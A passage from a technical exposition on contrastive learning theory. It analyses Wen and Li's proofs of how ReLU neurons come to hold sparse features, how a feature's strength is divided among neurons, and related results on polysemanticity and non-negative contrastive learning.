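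Noise also reduces the difference in growth between neurons above and below the threshold. With unit constants, the threshold at the start of stage II is $(\log d)^{1/4}$ standard deviations of the noise in a masked view, or 1.6 for 1,000 features. The noise often lifts a neuron past a threshold that the feature alone wouldn't reach. If we average over this noise and ignore the other features, a neuron 20% above its threshold grows at 19% of the stage I rate, and a neuron 20% below grows at 7%. Without noise, the formula gives 17% and zero. If the threshold and both correlations were twice as large relative to the weights, the neuron below would grow about 10% as fast as the neuron above, instead of 40%. Raising the threshold during stage II therefore makes the separation sharper, as long as the neurons above it grow enough to stay above it.

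### What Wen and Li prove about the strongest neuron

Stage II ends when the squared length of some neuron's weights is $d$ times what it was at the end of stage I. Wen and Li's Theorem D.5 describes the network at that moment:

- If neuron $i$ is lucky for feature $j$, then $|\alpha_{ij}| \ge \Omega(1)\,\|w_i\|$. Its correlation with the feature is at least a constant fraction of the length of its weights.
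- Every threshold satisfies $b_i \ge \frac{\mathrm{polylog}(d)}{\sqrt d}\,\|w_i\|$, where $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ is some power of $\log d$.
- Let $\alpha_j^\star$ be the largest $|\alpha_{ij}|$ among the lucky neurons for feature $j$. Then there is a constant $C_j = \Theta(1)$ such that $|\alpha_{ij}| \le C_j\,\alpha_j^\star$ for every candidate $i$ for that feature.

Here $\Omega(1)$ means a quantity that stays above some positive constant as $d$ grows, and $\Theta(1)$ means one that stays between two positive constants.

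The first result concerns a single lucky neuron, which is above its threshold for one feature and below it for all the others. Its correlation with that feature grows exponentially while the rest of its weights hardly change. The proof shows that nearly all of the added length therefore lies along that feature. In the example with thresholds proportional to length, suppose Neuron A has just reached the end of stage II, with weights about 32 times as long as at the beginning. Its cosine with the feature is above 0.999. Neuron B is far behind in absolute terms, but its cosine with the same feature is already about 0.97, so both neurons are nearly pure.

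No neuron can grow noticeably faster than it would with a threshold of zero, so a candidate's correlation is at most about its initial value times the full stage I growth. A lucky neuron grows more slowly than that at first. But Wen and Li argue that in about $d/\eta$ steps, its correlation grows by a power of $\log d$, while its threshold rises by only a constant factor. After that, the threshold is too small to matter, and the neuron grows at nearly the zero-threshold rate. The slow start therefore reduces its correlation by only a constant factor. The candidates' initial correlations also differ by at most a constant factor, so no candidate's correlation can exceed the lucky neuron's by more than a constant factor.

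That constant can allow large differences between neurons. With a fixed threshold, a neuron that starts 1% above it, the smallest margin Wen and Li's induction allows for a lucky neuron when $c_0 = 0.01$, ends up at about 1/101 of the correlation it would have reached with no threshold. A candidate that starts far above its threshold loses much less. A ratio of 100 between two correlations, or 10,000 between their squares, would therefore still count as constant, yet in any measurement of a trained network, the stronger neuron would look like the feature's only neuron.

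The theorem also gives no lower bound for candidates that aren't lucky, so it allows ten candidates to be equally strong or nine of them to be negligible. An unlucky candidate could even be stronger than the strongest lucky neuron, by a factor of up to $C_j$. For lucky neurons, the proof does give a bound in both directions, because the same comparison works for any lucky neuron, not only the strongest, which is how Liao and colleagues state their corresponding lemma. Two neurons lucky for the same feature can therefore differ by at most a constant factor at the end of stage II.

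Suppose a feature has five candidate neurons whose thresholds stay fixed at the cutoff for being a candidate. The tail of a normal distribution is roughly exponential that far out, so in half of all cases the leader's excess over the threshold is at least 1.6 times the runner-up's. It is at least ten times as large, as in the example of Neurons A and B, in only about one case in 200. The threshold typically turns a lead of about 5% into one of about 60%, which still leaves the runner-up with a substantial share.

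### Why the leader does not take everything

In stages I and II, the neurons hardly affect each other, since each one's growth depends on its own weights and threshold. They interact through the shares of the line-up, which stay nearly equal until the outputs are large enough for the negatives to stop the growth. The leader can therefore do little to suppress the others, which is one way a winner-take-all process could make its ratio to them grow without limit.

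Above the threshold, a neuron's correlation $\alpha$ grows at a percentage rate of $p(1 - b/\alpha)$. The larger correlation therefore grows faster, but this advantage fades quickly enough that the ratio between the two correlations stays bounded. At the start of the example, Neuron A grows at 17% of the full rate $p$ and Neuron B at 2%. By $pt = 5$, the figures are 97% and 75%.

In other learning problems, the leading neuron's advantage doesn't fade. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) analyses a phase of training in which fourth-order terms of the loss drive growth, and a small fraction of neurons grow much larger than a typical one. The derivative of a fourth power is proportional to a third power, so a simple version of this growth is $d\alpha/dt = \alpha^3$. From starts of 1.20 and 1.02, Neuron A would grow to infinity by the time Neuron B reached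 1.94. Real training would stop the growth before then, but Neuron B could already be negligible compared with Neuron A.

The different settings agree more closely on neurons that miss the initial cutoff. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) has a similar cutoff for supervised training. If a neuron misses it, its correlation with the feature stays at about its initial size, up to logarithmic factors. Such a neuron corresponds to one below its threshold in stage II. This correspondence does not show how the neurons above the cutoff divide the feature.

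A more recent result does have a single winner, but the competitors are features rather than neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each neuron's weights start as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Each wave also has a phase, which specifies where it begins, and the phases in a neuron's input and output weights have to line up. He, Wang and colleagues prove that a frequency with a large initial magnitude and well-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others in the same neuron, until the others are negligible.

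In the main experiment, the fixed number was 23 and the network had 512 neurons. Every neuron ended up with one of 11 frequencies, so about 47 neurons shared each frequency on average. Neurons with the same frequency had nearly identical magnitudes, but their phases were spread out, which allows the network to cancel the errors of individual neurons by combining them. So one frequency can dominate a neuron completely even though many other neurons share that frequency.

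### Raising the threshold by hand

Wen and Li raise the thresholds by hand to simplify the proof. In a footnote, they say that trained thresholds do rise on synthetic sparse data but fall if training uses no augmentation. They attribute the rise to the negative samples but do not analyze it.

The pull from positive pairs lowers a neuron's threshold, so it can't cause the rise. When both views take the neuron past its threshold in the same direction, a lower threshold makes both outputs larger and the pair more similar. During stage II, the weights are still so small that the negatives nearly cancel. In Wen and Li's model, a trained threshold should therefore fall at first, and it could rise only later, once the negatives have a real effect. The schedule raises the threshold earlier than gradient descent would.

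Allen-Zhu and Li also raised the thresholds by hand in their earlier supervised version. All neurons had the same threshold, which rose by a fixed amount per step until it reached a set level. They say that gradient descent would raise it automatically if the inputs contained enough random noise along the feature directions, but they left this case out because it would complicate the proofs significantly. As evidence for a rising threshold, they cite an image network trained on CIFAR-10 whose neurons responded to fewer and fewer inputs during training. A rising threshold would have that effect, but so would weights that turn towards rarer patterns.

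## What stops the growth, and how is the feature divided?

A feature's neurons stop growing once they together make samples that contain the feature easy to tell from samples that don't. Because this limit applies to their combined strength, they all stop at about the same time, and each keeps roughly the share of that strength it already had. One strong neuron or many weaker ones can reach the limit, and the loss is the same either way.

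### How similarity adds up

In stage III, a lucky neuron responds almost only to samples that contain its feature. If we ignore its threshold for now, it outputs about $\alpha_{ij}$ or $-\alpha_{ij}$, depending on the feature's sign in the sample. Both views of a sample contain the feature with the same sign, so the product of the neuron's two outputs is $\alpha_{ij}^2$. Adding these products over all the candidates gives the feature strength

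$$F_j = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}_j} \alpha_{ij}^2$$

The similarity between two inputs rises by $F_j$ if both contain feature $j$ with the same sign, and falls by $F_j$ if the signs are opposite. A neuron that carries two features adds cross terms to the similarity. Wen and Li show that these terms total at most order $\tau/\log d$, because few neurons are candidates for both features in any pair.

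An input's share of the line-up is proportional to $e^{\mathrm{Sim}/\tau}$, so each time $F_j$ rises by $\tau$, the weight of every matching input grows by a factor of about 2.7.

### Where pull and push cancel

Take a view $x^+$ that contains feature $j$ and nothing else, and a pure neuron for that feature. The positive pulls the neuron's correlation upwards. Negatives that contain the feature with the same sign push it down, and negatives with the opposite sign push it up. The net effect is proportional to

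$$\big[(1-p_{x^{++}}) - P_{\text{same}} + P_{\text{opp}}\big]\,\alpha_{ij}$$

where $P_{\text{same}}$ and $P_{\text{opp}}$ are the combined shares of those two groups of negatives. These are the corrected signs again, which Wen and Li themselves use in their proof that growth stops.

If the line-up contains many negatives, the expression simplifies to approximately

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 + \frac{p}{2}\,e^{F_j/\tau}}$$

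where $p$ is again the probability that a sample contains the feature. Half of the samples that contain it have the matching sign. With 1,000 features and $C = 1$, the growth slows as follows:

| $F_j/\tau$ | Growth compared with the full rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 7 | 49% |
| 9 | 11% |
| 11 | 2% |
| 14 | 0.1% |

The rate falls to half when $F_j = \tau\log(2/p)$, which is $6.94\,\tau$ here. Since $2/p$ is roughly $d$, this is close to $\tau \log d$, or $6.91\,\tau$. Samples with other features give the same result if there are enough negatives, because the features occur independently.

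The loss needn't be close to zero at this point. With 16,382 negatives, about 16 contain the same feature with the same sign. For a sample with only that feature, these negatives are as similar to $x^+$ as its true partner is, so the partner's share can't exceed about 6%. The positive still pulls strongly, but the matching negatives nearly cancel its pull. With 256 negatives, there is usually no such match, so the partner takes nearly the whole share as $F_j$ grows, and its pull fades. The rate falls to half at about $\tau \log 256$, or $5.5\,\tau$, so fewer negatives also mean a smaller budget.

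Wen and Li prove two bounds that fit this picture. They show in Lemma E.5 that a lucky neuron keeps growing as long as $F_j \le G_1\tau\log d$ for some constant $G_1$, at a percentage rate of at least $p$ divided by some power of $\log d$. They show in Lemma E.6 that the net pull is negligible once $F_j \ge G_2\tau\log d$ for some larger constant $G_2$.

The proof of Lemma E.5 must show that matching negatives don't yet push back hard. Adding feature $j$ to a negative multiplies its share by at most about $d^{2G_1}$, and only a fraction $p$ of the negatives contain the feature, so their total push stays small if $G_1$ is below one half. The division by a power of $\log d$ comes from counting only samples in which feature $j$ appears alone. With 1,000 features and $C=1$, these are about one in seven of the samples that contain it. In the rest, the other features may already be enough to pick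 out the partner, so the proof shows only that the pull from these other samples doesn't work against the neuron.

Growth stops before the net pull reaches zero, because of weight decay. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{p}{1+\frac{p}{2}e^{F_j/\tau}} = \lambda$$

Wen and Li allow the weight decay $\lambda$ to range from about $d^{-1.5}$ to $d^{-1}$. For 1,000 features, this puts the balance between $6.9\,\tau$ and $11\,\tau$. Stronger weight decay gives a smaller budget.

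### Every neuron stops at once

The balance equation contains $F_j$ but no individual correlation. One step of training changes each pure neuron for feature $j$ by

$$\alpha_{ij}^{(t+1)} \approx \left[1 - \eta\lambda + \frac{\eta p}{1+\frac{p}{2}e^{F_j/\tau}}\right]\alpha_{ij}^{(t)}$$

The factor in brackets is the same for every neuron, so all the correlations change by the same percentage, growing if the total is too small and shrinking if it is too large. A neuron that is ten times as strong as another when the budget fills stays ten times as strong.

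Chance differences between batches don't change the ratio either, because a batch with unusually many samples of feature $j$ speeds up the growth of all the feature's pure neurons by the same percentage.

The leader therefore affects its rivals only by filling the budget. Neuron B, which started slightly above its threshold in the earlier example, stops growing when Neuron A has made the feature strong enough, even if Neuron B is still weak. Neuron A's final share can depend heavily on when the budget fills. In that example, it has 82% of the strength at $pt = 2$ and 98% at $pt = 5$. If the budget filled at one of those points and the thresholds were negligible from then on, the division would stay as it was. In Wen and Li's theory, the initial weights are so small that the ratios settle long before the budget fills. A network with larger initial weights could fill its budget while the leads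 were still widening and end up with a more even division.

Wen and Li prove a weaker statement because they have to allow for thresholds, noise and mixed neurons. They show that throughout stage III, every lucky neuron's correlation is at least a constant fraction of the strongest candidate's (Induction Hypothesis E.2, part 4). To prove this, they compare the percentage growth of two neurons and add up the largest differences the error terms could cause. With constants set to 1, these differences could total about $\tfrac12\log d / d^{0.0096}$ over the last part of training. This bound tends to zero as $d$ goes to infinity, but for 1,000 features it is about 3, which is too large to rule out a big change in the ratio. It drops below 1 only when $d$ is above roughly $10^{250}$. For networks of realistic size, the argument for stable ratios therefore depends on the simpler update above.

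### Dividing a budget of 100

Suppose the budget is $F_j = 100$. One neuron can fill it with a correlation of 10, four equal neurons with correlations of 5 each, and twenty-five with correlations of 2 each. Because the correlations are squared, a moderate lead in correlation becomes a large lead in strength. If one neuron has a correlation of 10 and another has 1, the stronger one carries 99% of the total.

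Two numbers describe how concentrated a division is. One is the largest neuron's share, $\max_i \alpha_{ij}^2 / F_j$. The other is the effective number of neurons,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \alpha_{ij}^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \alpha_{ij}^4}$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ neurons are equally strong. Economists use the same formula to count the effective number of firms in a market. Neither measure comes from Wen and Li.

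| Correlations | $F_j$ | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 and 1 | 101 | 99% | 1.02 |
| 8.2, 4.6, 2.8, 1.6 and 0.7 | 99 | 68% | 2.0 |
| Four of 5 | 100 | 25% | 4 |
| Twenty-five of 2 | 100 | 4% | 25 |

The middle row is an estimate for a feature with five candidates, the average number in the example with 25,000 neurons and 1,000 features. It assumes that the thresholds stay fixed during stage II, so each candidate's final correlation is proportional to how far it started above its threshold. For that starting distance, the estimate uses the average for the strongest candidate, the average for the second strongest, and so on. The strongest neuron ends up with about two thirds of the feature and the runner-up with about a fifth, so one neuron would hold most of a typical feature but not all of it.

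The leader's share and the effective number are more useful together. A leader with 68% could have a single rival with 32%, which gives an effective number of 1.8, or a hundred tiny rivals, which gives 2.2. Neither measure shows whether the neurons are pure.

### What the budget implies for a lucky neuron

If $n$ candidates share the budget, the strongest has at least the average squared correlation, $F_j/n$. Its correlation is therefore at least $\sqrt{F_j/n}$. With a budget of 100, that is 4.5 for five candidates and 1.9 for twenty-eight. Every lucky neuron has at least a constant fraction $c$ of the strongest one's correlation, by part 4 of the induction hypothesis, so

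$$|\alpha_{ij}| \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{F_j}{n}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{G_1\,\tau\log d}{\Xi_2}}$$

Here $\Xi_2$ is Wen and Li's upper bound on the number of candidates, and it is of order $d^{2\gamma c_0}$. The last step uses Lemma E.5, which shows that the neurons keep growing until $F_j$ reaches $G_1\tau\log d$.

The paper's Theorem E.1, the main result on stage III, gives a lower bound of $\tau/\Xi_2$ for a lucky neuron, which is weaker than the bound above in the limit of large $d$. The theorem also shows that a neuron's correlation with any feature for which it isn't a candidate stays below the order of $1/(d^2\lambda)$, and that the average loss is at most of order $1/\log d$.

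The theorem covers the period from $d^{1.01}/\eta$ to $d^{1.99}/\eta$ steps. With 1,000 features and a learning rate of 0.01, this period would begin after about 107,000 steps, when stage I would still be under way by either of Wen and Li's definitions. The order of the stages, like much else in the proof, holds only for very large $d$.

### Could one neuron fill the budget?

The paper's upper limits on correlation differ. Theorem 3.4 in the main text allows a neuron's correlation with one of its dominant features to be as large as $\tau$, while Theorem E.1 in the appendix limits a lucky neuron's correlation to a constant that doesn't grow with $d$.

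To supply the whole budget, a sole neuron needs a correlation of about $\sqrt{\tau\log d}$, which is less than $\tau$ whenever $\tau$ is larger than $\log d$. For example, with 1,000 features and $\tau = (\log d)^2 \approx 48$, the budget of $\tau \log d$ is about 330, and one neuron could fill it with a correlation of about 18. The main theorem therefore allows a sole neuron, and the minimum number of pure neurons it guarantees per feature could be one.

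The appendix implies that a single neuron can't capture the feature when $d$ is large enough. If no correlation can exceed 5, a budget of 330 needs at least 14 neurons. The budget grows with $d$ but the limit on each neuron doesn't, so the number of neurons required grows too.

Wen and Li give only a brief argument for the constant limit, but one can reconstruct it from their other results. Suppose a feature has $L$ lucky neurons, each with at least a fraction $c$ of the strongest candidate's correlation. Then $F_j$ is at least $L c^2$ times the strongest neuron's squared correlation, and so

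$$\max_i |\alpha_{ij}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{F_j}{L}}$$

The budget is at most a power of $\log d$, while the number of lucky neurons is at least of order $d^{\gamma c_0/4}$, which eventually exceeds every power of $\log d$. So the strongest correlation stays below a constant and even goes to zero. The two upper limits are consistent, but the one in the main text is much looser.

This argument rules out sole neurons only at sizes that no network will reach. The exponent $\gamma c_0/4$ is at most 0.000025. If $\tau = (\log d)^2$, then $d^{0.000025}$ doesn't overtake $\tau\log d$ until $d$ is around $10^{750{,}000}$. The constant $c$ could also be small. If it were 1/100, the guaranteed minimum strengths of 10,000 other lucky neurons would together only just match the leader's.

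Liao and colleagues' version keeps an upper limit of order $\tau$ on the correlations, multiplied by the feature's frequency relative to that of the most common feature. Their stated range therefore doesn't rule out a single neuron capturing the feature either.

These theorems don't settle whether a single neuron captures a feature in a network of realistic size. That depends on how many candidate neurons the feature has, how far stage II spreads them apart, and when the budget fills.

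### Why the loss is the same for every split

When thresholds are negligible, a feature affects the similarity only through $F_j$. If two neurons with correlations of 6 and 8 replace one with a correlation of 10, $F_j$ stays at 100. Every similarity is therefore unchanged, and so are the loss and every share of the line-up.

Weight decay limits how strong a feature becomes, but it doesn't favour any division of the feature among neurons. It adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|w_i\|^2$ to the loss. A pure neuron's squared length equals its squared correlation with its feature, so the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j$, where the strength $F_j$ is the sum of the squared correlations with feature $j$. A feature of strength 100 adds $50\lambda$ to the penalty, whether one neuron carries it or twenty-five do.

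This is a special case of a more general symmetry. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) proves that if a contrastive loss depends only on inner products or distances between outputs, rotating all the outputs of an optimal network gives another optimal network, because rotation leaves those quantities unchanged. *CCAR* (2026) restates the result for InfoNCE and concludes that contrastive learning can't assign features to particular outputs without additional constraints.

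A rotation can also mix features. Suppose Neuron 1 has a correlation of 10 with Feature 1, and Neuron 2 has a correlation of 10 with Feature 2. A rotation can give Neuron 1 correlations of 6 and 8 with the two features, and Neuron 2 correlations of $-8$ and 6. Each feature still has a strength of 100, and the cross terms cancel. So when the thresholds are negligible, the loss requires neither that each neuron be pure, carrying only one feature, nor that each feature be carried by only one neuron. In Wen and Li's account, neurons become pure because of the random start and the thresholds of stage II.

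Wang and colleagues remove part of this freedom by forcing all outputs to be zero or positive. In their experiments, about 90% of the outputs were zero for any one image, compared with almost none in ordinary contrastive learning. They prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the outputs, if there are as many outputs as underlying classes and every class has at least one sample that belongs only to it.

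Duplicates are possible again when the network has spare outputs. If one output is $\phi$, the network can replace it and an unused output with $0.6\phi$ and $0.8\phi$. Both are non-negative, and every inner product is unchanged because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. Wang and colleagues suggest filling spare outputs with zeros, but this is only one of many equally good solutions. They think networks usually have spare outputs, since some outputs never respond. So their non-negativity constraint discourages mixing two features in one neuron, but it doesn't discourage spreading one feature over several neurons.

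*Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about a common version of InfoNCE in which all outputs have length one. Separating clusters of outputs further, or adding more clusters, improves the loss only up to a point that depends on the temperature. Beyond that point, many different arrangements have nearly the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain what a network learns.

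To prove that the average loss becomes small, Wen and Li compare the trained network with an artificial one that gives equal weight to all of a feature's lucky neurons. They treat the second output in each similarity as a constant, which lets them use a convex substitute for the loss. A standard argument then shows that, averaged over training, the real network does almost as well as the artificial one. This doesn't show that the real weights become equal, because the proof would also work with an artificial network that put each feature on a single lucky neuron.

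Thresholds can break the tie. With a threshold $b$, a neuron's output has size about $|\alpha_{ij}| - b$ when its feature is present, so every extra neuron loses another $b$. Suppose all thresholds are 0.5 and the budget is 100 as before. One neuron with a correlation of 10 contributes a similarity of about 90, four neurons of 5 contribute 81, and twenty-five neurons of 2 contribute about 56. Under equal thresholds, concentrating the feature in fewer neurons therefore gives more similarity for the same weight-decay penalty. If each threshold is proportional to the length of its neuron's weights, every way of dividing the feature loses the same percentage of similarity, and the tie remains.

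## When does one neuron hold a feature alone?

A single neuron ends up holding a feature if the feature started with only one candidate, or if training keeps suppressing the weaker candidates. A penalty on the size of the outputs suppresses them, as does a fixed threshold, though more slowly. The contrastive loss with ordinary weight decay does not. In some supervised problems, the first neuron to learn a feature removes the signal for learning it while the other candidates are still tiny.

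### Only one candidate

In the earlier example with 1,000 features, a network with 1,000 neurons has exactly one candidate for 90% of the features that have any. The share falls to 58% with 5,000 neurons and to 3% with 25,000. Features with a single candidate are therefore common only in networks that leave many features with no candidate.

When a feature has two candidates, one neuron can still capture nearly all of it. Suppose the thresholds stay fixed at the cutoff during stage II, so that each neuron's final correlation is proportional to how far it started above the cutoff. If those distances follow the roughly exponential tail of the normal distribution, the stronger neuron holds at least 90% of the feature's strength in half of all cases and at least 99% in about 18% of cases.

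Even if a feature has only one candidate neuron, that neuron may not end up holding it alone. With 5,000 neurons, a typical feature has about three more neurons just below the cutoff, within 10% of it, and noise lets those grow too, though more slowly.

### Making it costly to share

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared correlations, which is the same however a feature is divided among neurons. An ℓ1 penalty adds up the sizes of the outputs without squaring them, so it is larger when neurons share a feature. A threshold that doesn't rise with the length of the weights also works against sharing, as in the earlier example with thresholds of 0.5. The table compares them for an invented feature with a strength of 100, and none of its figures come from a published experiment.

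| Correlations | Weight decay (sum of squares) | ℓ1 penalty (sum of sizes) | Similarity with a fixed threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 100 | 10 | 81 |
| Four of 5 | 100 | 20 | 64 |
| Twenty-five of 2 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

With the threshold, one neuron with a correlation of 10 produces $(10-1)^2 = 81$, while four with correlations of 5 each produce $4 \times (5-1)^2 = 64$. To match the single neuron, the four would need correlations of 5.5 each, which would raise their weight-decay penalty by 21%.

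Training slowly moves towards one neuron holding the feature alone. Suppose two neurons have correlations of 8 and 6 with the feature after the budget has filled. The pull on each neuron is proportional to its output, so the first is pulled at 88% of the available rate and the second at 83%, while weight decay shrinks both by the same percentage. With a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the ratio between their correlations at first grows by about 5% every 100,000 steps. If the second neuron's correlation falls below 1, the feature alone no longer activates it, and weight decay gradually shrinks that correlation towards zero.

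An ℓ1 penalty is more direct. It shrinks every correlation by the same amount per step, whatever its size, so that (for positive correlations)

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = g\,\alpha_i - \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $g$ is the growth rate that the loss allows at the current feature strength. Subtracting one neuron's equation from another's removes $\mu$ and shows that the gap between them grows at rate $g$. Even with a full budget, $g$ stays above zero, because growth still has to make up for the penalty. So the gap keeps widening while the total strength stays about the same, and neurons at 8 and 6 end up at roughly 10 and 0. A weaker penalty slows this down without changing which neuron wins.

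### A winner-take-all network

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of competition in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A 2023 write-up of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the details.

Their network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. Each input contains exactly one feature. The network uses the same weights into and out of the hidden layer, with an ℓ1 penalty on the hidden neurons' outputs. Feature $i$ has a weight vector $W_i$, with one entry per hidden neuron, and the network reproduces the feature correctly when this vector has length 1.

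Leaving aside the other features, the loss pushes each weight $W_{ik}$ up in proportion to $(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,W_{ik}$, and the penalty pushes it down by a constant $\mu$. A weight grows only if it exceeds

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\|W_i\|^2}$$

The denominator is the part of the feature the network hasn't yet learned, so the cutoff rises during training. With $\mu = 0.01$, a weight has to exceed 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. The rising cutoff eliminates larger and larger weights until one is left. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that the number of neurons still carrying a feature falls with the inverse square of training time, and reaches one after a time of order $1/\mu$.

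Wen and Li's budget also stops growth when a feature is strong enough, but it slows every neuron by the same percentage. The constant subtraction makes the weaker neurons shrink once the budget is full. Lecomte and colleagues later suggested that noise in the neurons could also make them polysemantic.

### How one neuron can win two features

A neuron that is the only one to hold a feature may also hold other features. The neuron that starts out most correlated with Feature 3 is equally likely to be any of the $m$ neurons, so it has a $1/m$ chance of also being the one most correlated with Feature 8. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we expect about $n^2/(2m)$ pairs to share a neuron in this way. For 1,000 features and 25,000 neurons, that is 20 pairs, and getting the expected number below one takes about 500,000 neurons. Spare neurons therefore don't prevent sharing until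 their number approaches the square of the number of features.

In the autoencoder, the result of a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs are the same, each feature produces a false output for the other, and training pushes both weights down until at least one reaches zero. A different neuron then has to carry that feature. If the signs are opposite, the false outputs are negative and the ReLU at the output removes them, so the neuron can keep both features. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, so about $n^2/4m$ neurons should end up with two features. The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* agreed fairly well with this prediction.

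Wen and Li's features appear with both signs, so a neuron can't use the sign to tell two of them apart. A neuron that responds to both Features 3 and 8 makes some samples with Feature 3 look like samples with Feature 8, which the contrastive loss penalizes through its negative samples. But the negative samples have little effect in stage II, and a neuron that starts above its threshold for both features grows along both.

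A commenter on the write-up objected that the result probably depends on two features never appearing together, and expected far fewer mixed neurons, perhaps none, if features switched on independently. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, although nobody had yet measured how much this matters. The overlap that the objection relies on would be rare in Wen and Li's model with 1,000 features and unit constants, where a given pair appears together in about one sample in 270,000.

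Later work treats the mechanism as real but hard to identify from a trained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a neuron's mixed responses don't show whether the network ran out of neurons or the mixture arose by chance. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that in language models, a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may really respond to one word with several meanings.

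The argument that sparsity favours one neuron per feature also doesn't hold for features that often appear together. Suppose two features always appear together with the same sign, and each has a strength of 100. Two separate neurons give outputs of 10 each, for an ℓ1 norm of 20. One shared neuron can supply the same similarity with an output of about 14.1, so sharing lowers the ℓ1 norm. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for sparse autoencoders. It attributes both the splitting of features over several units and the mixing of features in one unit to frequent co-occurrence combined with a limit on how much the units may respond.

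### Why don't all neurons learn the same feature?

In a linear network, several neurons may learn the same feature, although we have assumed so far that they learn different ones. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) reformulates contrastive training as two alternating steps. One step weights each pair of samples, giving the most weight to different samples with similar outputs. The other changes the network to push those samples apart while keeping the two views of each sample together.

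Tian proves that, when the pair weights are held fixed, a deep linear network performs principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. At almost every local optimum, all first-layer neurons point along that direction, so extra neurons only duplicate it.

When several directions tie for the most variation, however, a one-layer network can end up with a different mixture of them in each neuron. Such a tie occurs in Wen and Li's stage I because all their features are equally common, so the linear stage doesn't ruin their result.

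Tian then added a ReLU and assumed that each sample contains at most one of several patterns. A network with a single hidden neuron now learns exactly one pattern, determined by its starting weights. During training, the neuron's weights on the patterns fall to zero one after another and stay there, until only one nonzero weight remains. For several hidden neurons, the theorem guarantees only that either they all learn the same pattern or their weights span more than one direction, so each neuron may not learn exactly one pattern, and the neurons may not differ at all.

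A second paper, *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning* (Tian, 2022), explains why different neurons can stay aligned with different patterns. Suppose each feature is present in a fraction $q$ of samples, independently of the others, and all features have a variance of 1. A ReLU neuron aligned with one feature responds only when that feature is present. After the ReLU, a fraction $(1-q)^2$ of that feature's variance is left, compared with $q$ for any other feature. At $q = 0.01$, these fractions are 0.98 and 0.01. The neuron's own feature keeps more of its variance than the others as long as $q$ is below about 0.38, and sparse features are well below that. A linear neuron responds to every sample, so the feature it is already aligned with gets no such advantage.

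Whether training stays at such a point also depends on the samples near the boundary where the neuron switches on, because a small change in the weights can switch the neuron on or off for them. Tian shows that unequal pair weights like those in InfoNCE can reduce these samples' influence, which may make more patterns stable than under a loss that weights all pairs equally.

None of this prevents several neurons from learning the same pattern. With the pair weights fixed and every neuron's weights kept at length one, the objective is a sum of terms with the same form, one per neuron, so two neurons that start close enough to the same pattern both end up on it. In Tian's experiments on artificial sequences, ReLU networks found more of the patterns when they had more neurons, while linear networks gained little. One example with 15 neurons for 3 patterns in each part of the input recovered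 all three, but the score used in these experiments counts only the best neuron for each pattern, so extra copies would not change it.

*Training Dynamics of Nonlinear Contrastive Learning Model in the High Dimensional Limit* (2024) adds that a feature's variance determines whether a network can learn it, while finer details of its distribution affect how large a range of starting weights leads to it. More neurons should learn a feature that can be reached from a larger range of starting weights.

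### Non-negative outputs prevent mixtures, not duplicates

Wang and colleagues' non-negative constraint allows several neurons to hold the same feature when the network has spare outputs. Extending their uniqueness proof shows that the constraint still prevents a neuron from mixing features.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of $m$ ideal outputs, one per class, and let the network have $k > m$ outputs. Under assumptions that include every class having a sample that belongs only to it, every other optimum has the form $T^\top\phi(x)$, where $T$ is an $m \times k$ matrix with $TT^\top = I$. For a sample that belongs only to class $c$, the outputs are non-negative and equal a positive multiple of row $c$ of $T$, so that row has no negative entries. The rows of $T$ are also orthogonal, and non-negative rows can be orthogonal only if no two of them have a positive entry in the same column, so each output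 carries at most one class. But a row can have many positive entries, as long as their squares add up to one, so one class can occupy many outputs.

An ℓ1 penalty would also break this tie, because splitting an output of 1 into 0.6 and 0.8 raises the ℓ1 norm from 1 to 1.4.

The experiments show large gains for some outputs. On ImageNet-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information about the image each output carries that no other output does. An output with a perfect copy would score zero. The average score of the top 100 outputs rose from 0.69 to 3.87 (in hundredths). The average over all outputs hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the rest must have scored slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy outputs, but copies would have the same effect.

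They also removed three quarters of the 2,048 outputs at random. A score for finding similar images fell from 14.2 to 8.2, compared with a drop from 10.9 to 10.0 for ordinary contrastive learning. If most features had many copies, keeping a random quarter of the outputs should have lowered the score less. Keeping the most active quarter instead did not lower the score.

A more direct test uses dSprites, a set of artificial images with known factors such as shape and position. It measures the gap between the output that is most informative about a factor and the second most informative one. The non-negative constraint raised this gap from 0.037 to 0.065, on a scale that goes up to 1. With a gap this small, either the leading output was barely ahead or no output carried much information about the factor, and in neither case does one neuron hold the factor alone. Wang and colleagues note that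 the way they made positive pairs may not suit these images.

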